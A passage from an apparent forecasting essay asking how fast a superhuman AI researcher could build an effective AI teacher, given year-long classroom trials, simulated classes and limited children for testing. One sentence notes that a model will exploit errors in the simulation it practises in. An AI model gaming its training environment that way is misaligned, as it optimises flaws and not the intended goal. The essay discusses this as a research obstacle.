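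Forecasts from earlier in 2026, such as Kwa's and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's, tended to give later dates, but the forecasters hadn't seen METR's November evidence. Some well-informed people had also expected a smaller speed-up, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The forecasters should probably now move their dates earlier, though perhaps not as far as 2027.

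### From research to everything else

The AI Futures Project expects Top-Expert-Dominating AI to follow very soon after a Superhuman AI Researcher. If the Researcher arrived in July 2027 and the more general system before the end of that year, less than a full school year would separate them. The forecast therefore depends on AI being able to learn whatever it needs without waiting to see how a class turns out. It may also leave teaching out, because Lifland and colleagues describe Top-Expert-Dominating AI as able to automate all white-collar work, which may not include running a class.

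People learn without much slow feedback, which is a good argument that AI could too. A trainee teacher may spend 600 hours in other teachers' classrooms before teaching her own class, and become quite good within a year or two. If AI systems doing this research found an equally efficient way to learn, a system that used it would need no more classroom experience than she does. Cameras in 24 classrooms could record 600 hours in a week. The AI researchers could search for this way of learning using quick tests, such as unfamiliar video games, and would need children only for the final tests.

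Such a system could then learn from many classes at once. If its copies taught 1,000 classes for a year and shared what they learned, it would gain as much experience as 25 teachers with forty-year careers. It could also have some teaching skill before it taught its first class. Language models became more persuasive than champion debaters without year-long experiments in persuasion, so at least one social skill can develop from text and general training.

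Simulated classes could give a model more practice at teaching. A developer could train one model on recordings of real classes to predict how children respond, then let another model teach the simulated children. To check the simulation, the developer would keep some classes out of the training data and test whether the first model predicted what happened in them. Current agents are poor at building training environments, but a Superhuman AI Researcher would by definition be better at it than the best people. It might also find early signs of how a child will be doing in July, such as how she approaches a hard problem in October.

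The first argument against AI research closing the remaining gaps is that designing improvements faster doesn't shorten the trials needed to test them. Suppose a developer needs three months to design an improved AI teacher and then ten months to try it for a school year. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the total time falls from 13 months to 10.3. If a one-month trial were enough, the total would fall from four months to 1.3, making research about three times as fast. AI would therefore speed up this research a lot only if a short trial could replace the long one.

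Short trials can reward the wrong thing, though, as first-exam results would have done at the US Air Force Academy. A developer could look for a better early sign, but would have to follow at least one group of children for the full year to test it. A simulation would need the same check, because a model will exploit errors in the simulation it practises in.

More ideas wouldn't necessarily help either. If AI researchers came up with 1,000 promising ways to teach, giving each a year-long trial in the 77 classes calculated earlier would take 77,000 classes, plus others with ordinary teachers for comparison. The researchers would have to discard nearly all the ideas using quicker, less reliable tests. Chip designers and mathematicians can buy more computing to test their ideas, but the number of children available for teaching trials is limited.

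In other work with people, some results take much longer to appear than others. A therapist can see within weeks whether a patient's mood has improved, but needs much longer to learn whether he has relapsed. A manager may find out only after a year or more that her best employees are leaving because of how she treats them. If the bold step succeeds, it should succeed first in jobs like handling insurance claims, where a model could practise on thousands of old cases with known outcomes.

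The two sides disagree mainly about what models lack. If they lack a general ability to learn from a little experience, AI researchers could develop it in the laboratory, and the models could then learn to teach much as people do. But if they lack detailed knowledge of how children respond over months, somebody has to collect it, and that can go no faster than children grow up. Human trainees start with much of this knowledge because they have been children and spent 13 years in classrooms, whereas a machine would have to get it from text, recordings and practice. Better methods could help the machine learn much more from each hour, which makes the bold step plausible, but the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI gives almost no indication of how much more.

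If a Superhuman AI Researcher appeared in July 2027 and built an AI teacher by September, the teacher might be excellent immediately, but its first end-of-year results would not arrive until July 2028. If the developer had to correct it twice based on such results, the third version would finish its first year in July 2030, however fast the AI researchers worked.
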